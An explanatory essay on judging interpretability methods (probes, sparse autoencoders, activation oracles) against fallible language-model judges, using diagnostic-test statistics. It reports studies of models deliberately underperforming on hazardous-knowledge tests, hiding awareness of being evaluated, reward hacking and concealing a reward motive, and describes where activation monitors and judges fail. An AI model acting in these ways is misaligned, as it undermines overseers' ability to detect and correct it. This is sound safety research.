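# Judging interpretability methods when the reference labels come from another fallible model

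## Interpretability methods and the models that grade them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, as opposed to what the model outputs. A large language model processes text in layers. At each layer it turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it uses to compute the next token. An interpretability method is any procedure that makes a claim about what those numbers represent. For example, it might claim that the model is treating a prompt as a test, or that the model has a particular word ready but never writes it. The model under study is called the subject model. Researchers now very often check a method's claims against the verdicts of another language model, called a judge. Judges make mistakes, which introduce errors into the method's score.

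One way to monitor a model for trouble is to read its answers and written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, worries that this will become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic, whose interpretability priorities Lindsey describes, found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no written reasoning. If monitoring has to move from text to activations, we will need to know how often the tools that read activations are wrong.

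### Probes, features and oracles

A linear probe is a direction in the space of activations plus a threshold. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used one to check whether the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents the difference between a test and real use. They collected activations from pairs of contrasting texts, one pointing to testing and the other to deployment, and used the difference between the two groups' averages as the probe's direction. For a new prompt, they took the dot product of each token's activations with this direction, averaged over the tokens, and compared the result with the threshold. Their chosen probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 on test and deployment prompts, while a classifier that used only prompt length got 0.584. AUROC is the chance that a random positive item scores higher than a random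 negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes need very little compute. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a probe for high-stakes conversations that rivals fine-tuned language-model monitors with as little as a millionth of the compute, and Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) proposes using probes to detect in real time when models cheat to earn reward in training.

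A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a much longer list of features *h*, most of them zero, from which a linear map can rebuild *x*. It needs no list of concepts in advance. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form as *h* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total size of *h*. The autoencoders in that paper had about 16,000 features each, of which roughly 50 to 820 were active at a given token. The features have no names, so someone, usually a language model, looks at the passages where a feature is active and writes an explanation of what they share. That explanation is the claim that needs testing. Nguyen and colleagues amplified a feature in Llama-3.3-70B with the explanation "Japanese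 emoticons and cutesy text expressions (kaomoji)" while the model was underperforming on purpose in a test of hazardous knowledge, and the model recovered about a fifth of its lost accuracy. A feature whose explanation mentions accuracy and truthfulness had no significant effect. Evidently, an explanation can fairly summarise where a feature is active without being a good guide to what the feature does.

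An activation oracle is itself a language model. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of several subject models to take activations as input alongside an ordinary question. They rescale an activation from the subject model and add it to the oracle's activations at a placeholder in the prompt, and the oracle then writes an answer. One test uses twenty models that other researchers had trained to play Taboo, each giving hints about a secret word such as "moon" without writing it. The oracle gets activations from a prompt that demands the word, plus the question "What is the secret word in this text?" It was right 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability technique. It also often guesses wrong, and because it was not trained to express uncertainty, its wrong guesses look like its right ones.

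Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dropped the question. One model writes a description of an activation, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards them for a close match.

An oracle is a whole language model, so it can draw conclusions that the subject model hasn't drawn. Anthropic's post accompanying the oracle work gives the example of a subject model that has noticed several things about a user but hasn't connected them. The oracle might connect them itself and answer that the user is Irish. A probe is less likely to do this because it computes only a single dot product, which leaves little room for inference.

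### Three jobs for a judge

A judge can label the same items that the method labels. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), linear probes and prompted GPT-4o models both classify arguments as deceptive or not. GPT-4o serves as a competitor, to compare performance with cost. A team with no answer key could use GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference labels, and a probe would then score well by agreeing with GPT-4o. Oracles can also label items. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask an oracle whether the subject model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. They present the two options in both orders, because the order can sway the answer, and compare how strongly the oracle favours each word.

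Exact string matching is too strict for grading free-text answers. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), for example, an oracle answers "tree" when the hidden word is "leaf", or "banner" when it is "flag". Claude Sonnet therefore grades each answer from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (the exact word), and the success rate is higher if a 2 also counts as a success. Karvonen and colleagues had an automated investigator use the oracle to work out what a model had been fine-tuned on, and gpt-5-mini then scored the investigator's final hypothesis from 1 to 5. Naming the rough topic earns a 2. A 5 requires saying that the training was unsafe and may have left the model misaligned, but most of the models showed no bad behavior outside their narrow topic, so it is unclear whether an accurate hypothesis could score above 2. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*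 reports responses too vague to be falsifiable, which are harder to grade, but a judge with a rubric must still score them. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues built a test suite for oracles in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), but they caution that language-model judges are noisy on open-ended outputs.

In the procedure that Wang and colleagues use for sparse autoencoder features, a language model drafts an explanation of a feature from example passages. It then acts as the judge, using only the explanation to predict which new passages activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. The predictions are about whole passages in detection scoring and about highlighted words within passages in fuzzing. The correct answers are not in doubt, because a computer records whether the feature was active, but the judge can still make mistakes. A low score can therefore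 mean that the explanation is bad or that the judge misapplied a good one.

### Why models do the grading

Researchers use models as graders largely because there is too much to grade by hand. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders and scored 1,000 features in each, producing 90,000 explanations, each with its own batch of predictions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for transcripts in which a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, generated a description of the activations at each token, and had a grader decide whether the description mentioned an evaluation. Two of the researchers checked the grader by hand on 186 descriptions, fewer than four transcripts' worth. The team also hand-graded 22 of the long reports that its automated auditors produced. At this scale, a research budget allows people to check a model's grading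 but not to do all of it themselves.

Paying for more human review would not fully solve the problem, because nobody can see a belief in a few thousand raw numbers. Human reviewers of an interpretability method therefore judge related text, such as what the subject model was processing or the description the method wrote. The two hand-graders agreed with their automated grader 97% of the time, which is reassuring about whether a description mentions an evaluation but does not settle whether the subject model suspected one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say explicitly that they cannot observe the model's true belief. They instead tested whether their measure moved in the expected direction, for instance whether it fell when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. It mostly did, though several of the drops were within noise.

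Planting facts in a model is the main way to avoid relying on another fallible model's labels. If researchers train a secret word into a model, they know the right answer without reading any activations. The word is then a trusted label, meaning one from a dependable source. This design also limits lucky guessing. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the oracle never sees the subject model's text. Without the activations, its input would be the same for all twenty secret words, so no method could get more than one in twenty right. But trusted labels exist only for facts that someone thought to plant, and Karvonen and colleagues concede that their narrowly fine-tuned models are simpler than any that realistic training produces.

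### The vocabulary of diagnostic tests

Medicine has a settled vocabulary for scoring a test against a comparison, set out in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The target condition is the fact that a test is supposed to detect. The reference standard is the best available way of establishing that fact, and its result for one item is the reference label. Medical papers call the new test the index test, and here it is the method under test. The guidance's worked example has 220 patients, but it would work equally well with 220 transcripts that a probe sorts into "the model suspects a test" and "it does not".

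| | Reference label: present | Reference label: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method under test: positive** | 44 | 1 | 45 |
| **Method under test: negative** | 7 | 168 | 175 |
| **Total** | 51 | 169 | 220 |

Sensitivity is the share of items with the condition that the method labels positive, 44 of 51 (86.3%). Specificity is the share of items without the condition that it labels negative, 168 of 169 (99.4%). Prevalence is the share of all items with the condition, 51 of 220 (23.2%). These three numbers and the total are enough to rebuild the table.

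Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which comes to about 0.86 here. A perfect method scores 1. A method scores 0 if it returns "positive" equally often on items with and without the condition, and the FDA notes that such a test has no diagnostic value. Accuracy can hide this, since a probe that called all 220 transcripts negative would have a J of 0 but still be right on 169 of them, or nearly 77%. Nguyen and colleagues set their probe's threshold where J was highest on one dataset, then kept that threshold for all the others.

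With only 51 positive items, the sensitivity in the table is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.3% to 93.2%. More items would narrow the interval but would not remove the bias caused by errors in the reference standard. When the comparison is not a genuine reference standard, the FDA says manufacturers should report the results of the same calculations as "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. Most language-model judges would fall under that rule. Statisticians often use the terms apparent sensitivity and apparent specificity for values calculated by treating fallible labels as the truth. These values can be too low, but they can also be too high if the method and the judge tend to be wrong on the same items (shared errors, or conditional dependence in the statistical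 literature).

### Two quantities that need different corrections

When an oracle answers in free text, the quantity to estimate is the share of its answers that are truly right. In medical terms this share is a prevalence, with "this answer is right" as the target condition. Only the judge labels the answers, so sensitivity is the share of right answers the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails. The prevalence depends on which questions are asked and when the oracle may decline to answer. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues measured 46.6% correct answers. They then sampled ten answers per item and kept an item only if at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of the kept answers were right.

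When a probe sorts transcripts, both the probe and the judge label every item, and the unknowns are the probe's sensitivity and specificity. The prevalence of the condition still affects the calculation, although it isn't the quantity of interest.

The same oracle can produce answers for someone else to grade, as when it is asked for a secret word, or label items itself, as when it is asked a yes-or-no question. When it labels items, a single "percent correct" can mislead badly. On a task about detecting sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle had 50% accuracy, no better than chance. Oracles built on the Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question, and one that always did so would have a specificity of 1, a sensitivity of 0 and a J of 0. But the gap between the oracle's internal scores for "Yes" and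 "No" separated the two kinds of item with an AUROC of 0.83, so most of its apparent failure came from a badly placed threshold.

Correcting a judge's marks to recover the true share of right answers requires knowing the judge's two error rates on those answers. Recovering a probe's sensitivity from its agreement with a judge also requires knowing how often the probe and the judge err on the same items, which is much harder to find out.

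Medical statisticians have spent decades working out how to evaluate a new test when the only available comparison is imperfect. Their corrections rest on assumptions, such as that the two tests err independently or that error rates from one group of patients hold in another. These assumptions are especially hard to defend in interpretability. In the work of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model that wrote the descriptions began as a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 and was trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check its descriptions for false claims. The question is which of medicine's corrections still give the right answer when the new test is an interpretability method and the imperfect comparison is a language model, and what a researcher would have to measure to find out.

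## What the reference labels are supposed to record

An error rate is the share of items on which a label differs from the truth, so it depends on what the label is supposed to record and is undefined until someone specifies that. For example, a PCR test for infection detects a microbe's DNA by copying it, while a culture test checks whether anything in the sample will grow. Suppose 100 patients take both tests. Thirty have a living infection, and another ten have recovered but still carry fragments of the dead microbe's DNA. If both tests work perfectly, PCR is positive for 40 patients and culture for 30. For a hospital whose target condition is living infection, PCR has a specificity of 60 out of 70, or 86%. For a laboratory whose target condition is the presence of the microbe's DNA, PCR makes no errors and culture has a sensitivity of 30 out of 40, or 75%.

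The problem is harder in interpretability because a probe and a judge can disagree and both be right. Suppose a judge searches a transcript for signs that the model suspects a test and finds none, but a probe on the activations gives a high score. The probe could be wrong, or the judge could have missed a hint, but the model could also have represented a suspicion that it never wrote down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute results in which evaluation awareness rose or fell between two Claude models depending on how it was measured. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, the detection rate rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6. The rate at which the models brought it up unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

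At least four different facts could sit behind the label "the model suspects a test":

| Target condition | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The prompt came from a test | A record of where the prompt came from |
| The model wrote that it suspected a test | A careful reader |
| The activations carry the idea of a test | A method that works on activations |
| A suspicion changed what the model did | An experiment that adds or removes the suspicion |

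Any of these can be true without the others. A user may try out a jailbreak on a deployed model, which makes a real conversation a kind of test, and a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their method on 50 ordinary coding sessions as a control, and it flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Both flags are correct if the target condition is that the activations represent the idea of a test, but they are probably false alarms if the condition is that the model thinks it is being tested.

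### Why readings of evaluation awareness have no answer key

Those flags come from a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in words and a second model rebuilds the activation from that description. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the second model does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation exactly. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions are readable because training started with summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which the team had asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The researchers acknowledge that this builds unknown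 biases into the descriptions.

Some claims in the descriptions are about the text that the subject model was processing, and these are easy to check. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. Across many passages, claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. But a claim that the model thinks it is in a test can't be checked against the passage, and the belief itself can't be observed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they cannot validate such claims against ground truth.

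Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic was one of their three indirect checks. In another, they compared evaluations with real use. Their method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the models never mentioned a test in writing. They also tried steering, or adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. They computed the vector from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. Adding it raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them.

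The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks. The vector comes from text about testing, so the experiment shows that the descriptions respond to that direction in the activations, but not that the direction amounts to a suspicion, which is the point in dispute. The comparison with real use doesn't depend on such a vector, but it only supports an expectation about groups of transcripts. Sensitivity and specificity require a label for each transcript, and no transcript has one. The researchers accept this limit. They flag a transcript if even one of the 50 sampled descriptions mentions an evaluation, a rule they call arbitrary, and sampling more tokens could only raise the share of transcripts flagged. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found less awareness of being tested than the model had stated in its own writing, apparently because most of the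 sampled tokens fell outside the relevant passage. The researchers recommend using the readings to compare conditions, not to estimate how often a model suspects a test.

### Facts planted by training

Planted facts do give an answer for each item. On the secret-word task, the four oracles in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* were right on 17% to 65% of samples. But the planted fact is that the model has learned a word, and that word may still be absent from a given activation. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was right 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through the subject model, but only 6% of the time with activations from halfway through, close to the 5% expected from guessing. Either the oracle failed to find the word at the halfway point or the word wasn't there in a usable form. The label is the same for both layers, so we can't use it to determine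 which explanation is right.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words. A linear probe then identified the word almost perfectly, even when the prompt was unrelated to it. The researchers warn that the probe may have learned to recognise the copy rather than the word, because activations from the same copies appeared in both its training and test data. Even if an activation from an off-topic conversation did carry a trace of the word, that would not show that the model was using the word at that moment. The planted word could therefore be used to label at least three target conditions: the model has learned the word, this activation carries a trace of it, or the model is using it now.

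Comparing two methods on the same items can still locate an error. For subject models trained to give hints, an ordinary oracle named the exact secret word 94% of the time. An oracle trained on activations from a subject with the same secret did so only 35% of the time. The first oracle's success shows the word was usually recoverable, so most of the second oracle's failures must come from the oracle itself. Probes could still find the word inside the second oracle when it failed to name it.

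A model's suspicion that it is being tested varies from prompt to prompt, unlike a secret word, which stays the same in every conversation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* therefore trains a model to show a behaviour that should vary too. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on transcripts edited to keep the symbol but remove any written discussion of evaluations. The symbol is supposed to label each prompt by whether the model recognised it as a test.

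Telling the model whether it is being evaluated does change how often the symbol appears. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers when the researchers told the model only which family it belonged to, and in 94.3% when they added that it was being evaluated. When they told it that it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every reported dataset. Without either statement, the symbol mostly depends on what the question looks like. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Across prompts, its correlation with the original model's written remarks about test-like questions was 0.42, but with remarks about someone's intent to evaluate it was −0.09. Training probably explains some of this, because it rewarded the symbol on benchmark questions and penalised it on conversations with real users. The symbol may therefore record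 whether a prompt looks like an exam more than whether the model thinks someone is checking its behaviour.

The planted label also misses cases. In simulated corporate scenarios that give a model the chance to do harm, the symbol appeared in 0.4% of answers even when the researchers had stated that the scenario was an evaluation. The model may not have registered the statement, or it may have registered it but failed to produce the symbol because the format was unfamiliar. The researchers treat such tasks as outside the range of the model's training.

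This matters for the study's main result, that no interpretability method recovered the label reliably. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets, and the best readout from an activation oracle had 0.632. But six of the ten probes learned from sentences in which, according to a GPT-5.6 Terra judge, the original model wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers also used that judge's labels to choose the layer for all ten probes. They therefore tuned the probes to what the original model writes but scored them on when another model emits a symbol. A low score could mean that the probes are poor, that these two targets differ, or that the symbol is a noisy label. A high score can also mislead, since on one dataset the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

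### Planted cases may be easier than natural ones

Medical researchers worry about spectrum bias, where a test may distinguish patients with advanced disease from healthy volunteers very well but do worse in a clinic full of early cases and people who have similar symptoms without the disease. Sensitivity depends on the mix of cases among people who have the condition, and specificity depends on the mix among those who don't. The same worry applies to planted facts in AI models, because researchers usually plant them by training the model briefly on a single topic.

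Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a particular trait so that they can study it. The team used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in small models of about a billion parameters, using seven training methods and two base models. They adjusted the amount of training so that different versions showed the quirk about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points. Otherwise, a quirk might seem easier to interpret only because it appeared more often.

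Large differences remained. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that the team had trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in "students", which were fresh models trained on the outputs of a quirky one. The rate was 5.6% for students whose quirky teacher had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The team's most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the preference data of a full training run, also produced models that were hard to interpret, with an average rate of 10.8%. Diluting the quirk with unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, oracle accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four.

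An oracle's sensitivity to "this model has a fixation on submarines" therefore varies, even at a fixed strength of behaviour. The more realistic versions were mostly harder to detect, which suggests that scores on conventionally planted facts are too optimistic. But these results don't justify lowering scores by a fixed amount to estimate performance on natural cases, because the models were tiny by current standards, the quirks were harmless, and the ranking of training methods often changed with the quirk or the base model.

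Szablewski and colleagues also estimated false alarms by applying the judge for one quirk to results from models with a different quirk. If the submarine judge finds submarines in a model trained only on false cake facts, something other than the planted quirk is responsible. They call the resulting level the noise floor. For oracles, it was zero at one layer and at most 6.4% at the other, almost entirely because of a single prompt about a future with intelligent machines. Sparse autoencoders did much worse. On the main measure, only one of twelve model versions rose above the floor. In that version, 6.2% of active features were relevant to its quirk, which might have looked like a modest success without the floor of 5.7% for comparison.

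A noise floor estimates the false positives of the method and the judge combined, but not their misses. It also depends on which negative cases the researchers choose, which is the other source of spectrum bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore included in their controls real user traffic flagged as harmful or as attempted jailbreaks, because it can resemble a safety test. Researchers can also use planted cases to measure a judge's own error rates, but they would again have to ask how representative those cases are.

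### Labels from interventions

An experiment can sometimes establish what a model is doing without anyone planting a fact. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) test whether a model that writes out long multiplication uses its written steps. For 62 × 79, the steps are 558 (9 × 62) and 4,340 (70 × 62), which add up to 4,898. They change one of these numbers while the model is writing, for example from 558 to 561. If the model then writes 4,901, its sum depends on the written steps. If it still writes 4,898, it has probably recalled the answer directly. They alter each number in a separate trial, by up to nine in either direction, and label the item as following the steps if the sum shifts by exactly the same amount in at least one trial.

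By this measure, Qwen3-8B followed its written steps 66.3% of the time. The larger Qwen3-14B was more accurate at multiplication but followed its steps only 45.6% of the time. For 23.6% of Qwen3-8B's answers, the written working added up correctly but the model did not rely on it. A judge with only the text would reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the model had reached those answers using the written steps.

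Causal labels still depend on researchers' choices. A model that uses the altered number but makes an addition error gets the label "recall" because its sum doesn't match exactly. In a second task, the researchers added a misleading hint to a question and counted the model as influenced if the hint raised the probability of the suggested answer by more than 0.1. With a lower threshold, they would have counted more of the same models as influenced.

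Hong and colleagues also compared the multiplication labels with a tool that measures how much the model attends to the written steps while producing the sum. The two agreed on 78% of items for Gemma2-9B, 73% for Llama3.1-8B and 65% for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-8B, labelling every item "follows the steps" would have done just as well, with about 66% agreement. A model can attend to a number without using it, so some of the disagreement may come from the labels and the tool measuring different things.

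Multiplication suits this approach because researchers can change one number and predict exactly what should follow. A model's suspicion that it is being tested has no such number, so researchers have to alter the prompt or steer the model, and they can predict the effect much less precisely.

### People and judges as the source of truth

When the target condition concerns text, a careful human reader is a good source of truth. To check the GPT-5.6 Terra judge in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, one of the researchers labelled 50 samples of a model's reasoning and agreed with the judge on 47. This supports the judge's labels as a record of what the model wrote. It gives less evidence about what the judge misses, because the judge had marked only 15 of the samples negative. The researcher agreed with all 15, but that is compatible with a true error rate of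 almost one in five among the negatives.

Human labels can also lose their independence from the judge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their 22 hand-graded audit reports to revise the judge's instructions until its grades matched their own. They then froze the instructions and used the judge on every report. This is a sensible way to write instructions, but because they were revised to fit those 22 reports, the agreement there can't show how accurate the judge is on new ones.

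With judge labels alone, the target condition is whatever the judge's instructions specify. The GPT-5.6 Terra judge received only the model's reasoning, without the question it was answering. This caused confusion on a task in which the model assessed whether another AI's answer was safe, because ordinary work on that task sounds like talk about evaluations. The researchers added two examples to the instructions to prevent this. Judge labels of this kind may be quite accurate about what a model writes, but they give only a lower bound on what it suspects.

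### Answers with no clear label

Some answers are too vague to be right or wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports that such answers made up about half of the oracles' free text in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. For instance, "The model is considering how to respond" would fit almost any activation. Suppose an oracle gives 100 answers, and 50 are vague, 30 are right and 20 are wrong. Its accuracy is 60% if the vague answers are dropped, 30% if they count as wrong, and 80% if a generous judge marks them right. Better labels for the 50 clear answers would not narrow that range.

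Researchers have handled this in several ways. The confidence study counts any output without one of the 20 candidate words as wrong, including empty outputs, which were 14% of the total for Qwen3.6-27B. It also tries a forced choice, in which the oracle scores each of the 20 words and the highest-scoring one is taken as its answer. Forced choice was more accurate for every oracle, and more than twice as accurate for one. But it requires a list of possible answers, and it measures which word the oracle scores highest, not what it would report unprompted. AObench, Bauer and colleagues' test suite, avoids some of the vagueness by using yes-or-no questions.

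Dropping answers changes which items the score describes. Bauer and colleagues' 94.3% accuracy on secret words, for example, describes fewer than a fifth of the items. Hong and colleagues excluded outputs that never reached a final answer, which left fewer than 330 of 600 prompts for one reasoning model. After one form of training, the same model answered more than 550, so a fair comparison of the two versions had to use only the prompts both had answered. It is better to report the share of unclear answers alongside the accuracy on the rest.

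Other items are clear but have more than one defensible label. When Szablewski and colleagues checked the judges that decide whether a response shows a quirk, accuracy was about 99% for cake facts and submarines but 89% for Italian food. They attributed the gap to preferences being subjective. A reply that recommends risotto might show a bias or might just be a good suggestion. For their oracle results, they averaged the verdicts of a lenient judge, which required only the right topic, and a stricter one with criteria specific to each quirk. The average is a reasonable summary, but it isn't the error rate under either definition.

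The choice of labelling rule can matter a great deal. Hong and colleagues examined cases where a misleading hint had influenced Qwen3-8B's answer. They found that the model acknowledged the hint in 91% to 93% of cases if the judge looked at everything the model wrote, including its preliminary reasoning, but in only 24% to 41% if the judge looked only at the final answer. The lower range is relevant to someone worried about what users can see, and the higher one to someone monitoring the reasoning. If researchers accept only one of these defensible labels as correct, a method that follows the other will appear to make mistakes, and no statistical correction will show that it hasn't. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the rule before scoring or by reporting the score under both rules.

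### Claims that may have no fact behind them

A more radical objection is that there is no fact that would make some interpretability claims right or wrong. For example, we normally use "suspects" to describe people. A network might have one pattern that responds to exam formats, another that responds to implausible stories and a third that makes it more cautious, with nothing that ties them together as a suspicion. Whether the network suspects a test would then depend on how the speaker chose to use the word, and a reference label would record that choice.

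The § model gives this some support. On the multiple-choice exam, it still used the symbol in 98.3% of answers when told that it was deployed, but in only 0.1% when told that it was not being evaluated. If the model had a single belief about being tested, both statements might be expected to affect it. The researchers' alternative explanation is that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so telling the model it is deployed doesn't rule out a test. And since they trained the symbol into the model, its behaviour may not reveal much about how other models represent tests.

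A claim about a network can have testable consequences even if words like "suspects" describe the network poorly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it". Their autoencoder's description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. They edited the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the intervention was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time and sometimes produced garbled lines. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may simply have made that word more likely.

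A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting difference vector at a single token. This made odd answers more common than a random vector of the same kind did, although the edit contained no request for an odd number. The effect is fragile, since the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

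Such a result doesn't show that the description has the right words, because "expects a penalty for even numbers" and "is inclined to do what the user asked" both predict more odd answers. But if the user asked for an even number, only the first would still predict more odd answers. Researchers could write down predictions like these in advance and use the outcomes as reference labels. The method would then have an error rate that doesn't depend on whether a network can have suspicions. If two descriptions predict the same result in every possible experiment, no such label could separate them, and there would be no reason to count one of them as an error.

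## How a fallible reference distorts a measured score

Once researchers decide what the labels should record, a judge has definite error rates, and we can work out how its errors change the score of a method it grades. The effect depends on how common the target condition is and on whether the method and the judge make mistakes on the same items. A good method usually looks worse than it is if their mistakes are unrelated, but a flawed method can score higher than a perfect one if it makes the same mistakes as the judge.

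Suppose a subject model suspects it is being tested in 100 of 1,000 transcripts. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 labels 85 of those 100 transcripts positive, along with 45 of the other 900. A probe has a sensitivity of 0.90 and the same specificity, so it is slightly better than the judge. The researchers don't know any of these rates. They have only the judge's 130 positive and 870 negative labels, and they score the probe as if those labels were correct.

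### Independent errors

Two labellers err independently if, among items with the same true status, a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by the other. If the probe and the judge err independently, the probe flags on average 90% of the 85 true positives that the judge labelled correctly, or 76.5, and 5% of the 45 true negatives that the judge wrongly marked positive, or 2.25. The probe therefore agrees with 78.75 of the judge's 130 positive labels. Its apparent sensitivity is 60.6%, although its true sensitivity is 90%.

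Most of the loss comes from the judge's 45 false positives. The probe correctly labels nearly all of them negative, but each of these correct answers counts as a miss. Even a perfect probe would match only the 85 correct labels among the judge's 130 positives, giving it an apparent sensitivity of 65.4%.

Apparent specificity falls much less. The judge's 870 negative labels cover 855 actual negatives and 15 actual positives that it missed. The probe labels 812.25 of the former and 1.5 of the latter negative, which gives an apparent specificity of 93.5%. A perfect probe would score 98.3%.

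Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the general formulas. Let *p* be the prevalence, *s* and *c* the sensitivity and specificity of the method under test, and *S* and *C* those of the judge. The judge marks a share *m* = *pS* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *C*) of all items positive. Then:

Apparent sensitivity = [*psS* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *C*)] / *m*

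Apparent specificity = [*p*(1 − *s*)(1 − *S*) + (1 − *p*)*cC*] / (1 − *m*)

The apparent sensitivity minus the true sensitivity is −(1 − *p*)(1 − *C*)(*s* + *c* − 1)/*m*. For any method that does better than chance, this error is negative unless *C* = 1, when it is zero. So measuring the method's sensitivity without bias requires a judge with perfect specificity. By the same argument, measuring its specificity without bias requires a judge with perfect sensitivity.

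With the same judge and the same probe, the results change a great deal with prevalence:

| True positives per 1,000 | Apparent sensitivity, flawed probe | Apparent sensitivity, perfect probe | Apparent specificity, flawed probe | Apparent specificity, perfect probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 85.3% | 94.4% | 83.4% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 60.6% | 65.4% | 93.5% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 17.5% | 14.7% | 94.9% | 99.8% |

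When the condition is rare, true negatives are so common that even a small false positive rate produces more false positives than there are real cases. With 10 true positives per 1,000, only 8.5 of the judge's 58 positive labels are right. The flawed probe then has a higher apparent sensitivity than the perfect one, even though its errors are independent of the judge's, because a few of its false positives coincide with the judge's by chance.

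The judge's misses lower apparent specificity, especially when the condition is common. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) gives the example of a study of chest CT scans for COVID-19, which found a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of only 25% against a single PCR test. PCR can miss early infections, so some of the scans' apparent false alarms may have been real cases.

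Youden's J ranks probes more reliably than sensitivity alone. With independent errors, the apparent J is the true J multiplied by a factor that depends only on the judge and the prevalence. This factor is the share of the judge's positive labels that are right, plus the share of its negative labels that are right, minus one. In the main example the factor is 0.654 + 0.983 − 1 = 0.637, which turns the probe's true J of 0.85 into 0.54. When only 10 in 1,000 cases are truly positive, the factor falls to about 0.14. The scores become very small, but the perfect probe still ranks first.

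### Shared errors

The assumption that errors are independent is often doubtful in medicine. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnostic tests for animals, notes that tests with similar procedures tend to misdiagnose the same animals. It measures shared errors on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means that two tests misdiagnose exactly the same animals. Subtil and colleagues add that most tests detect severe cases more easily than mild ones, so two tests may miss the same mild cases even if they work differently.

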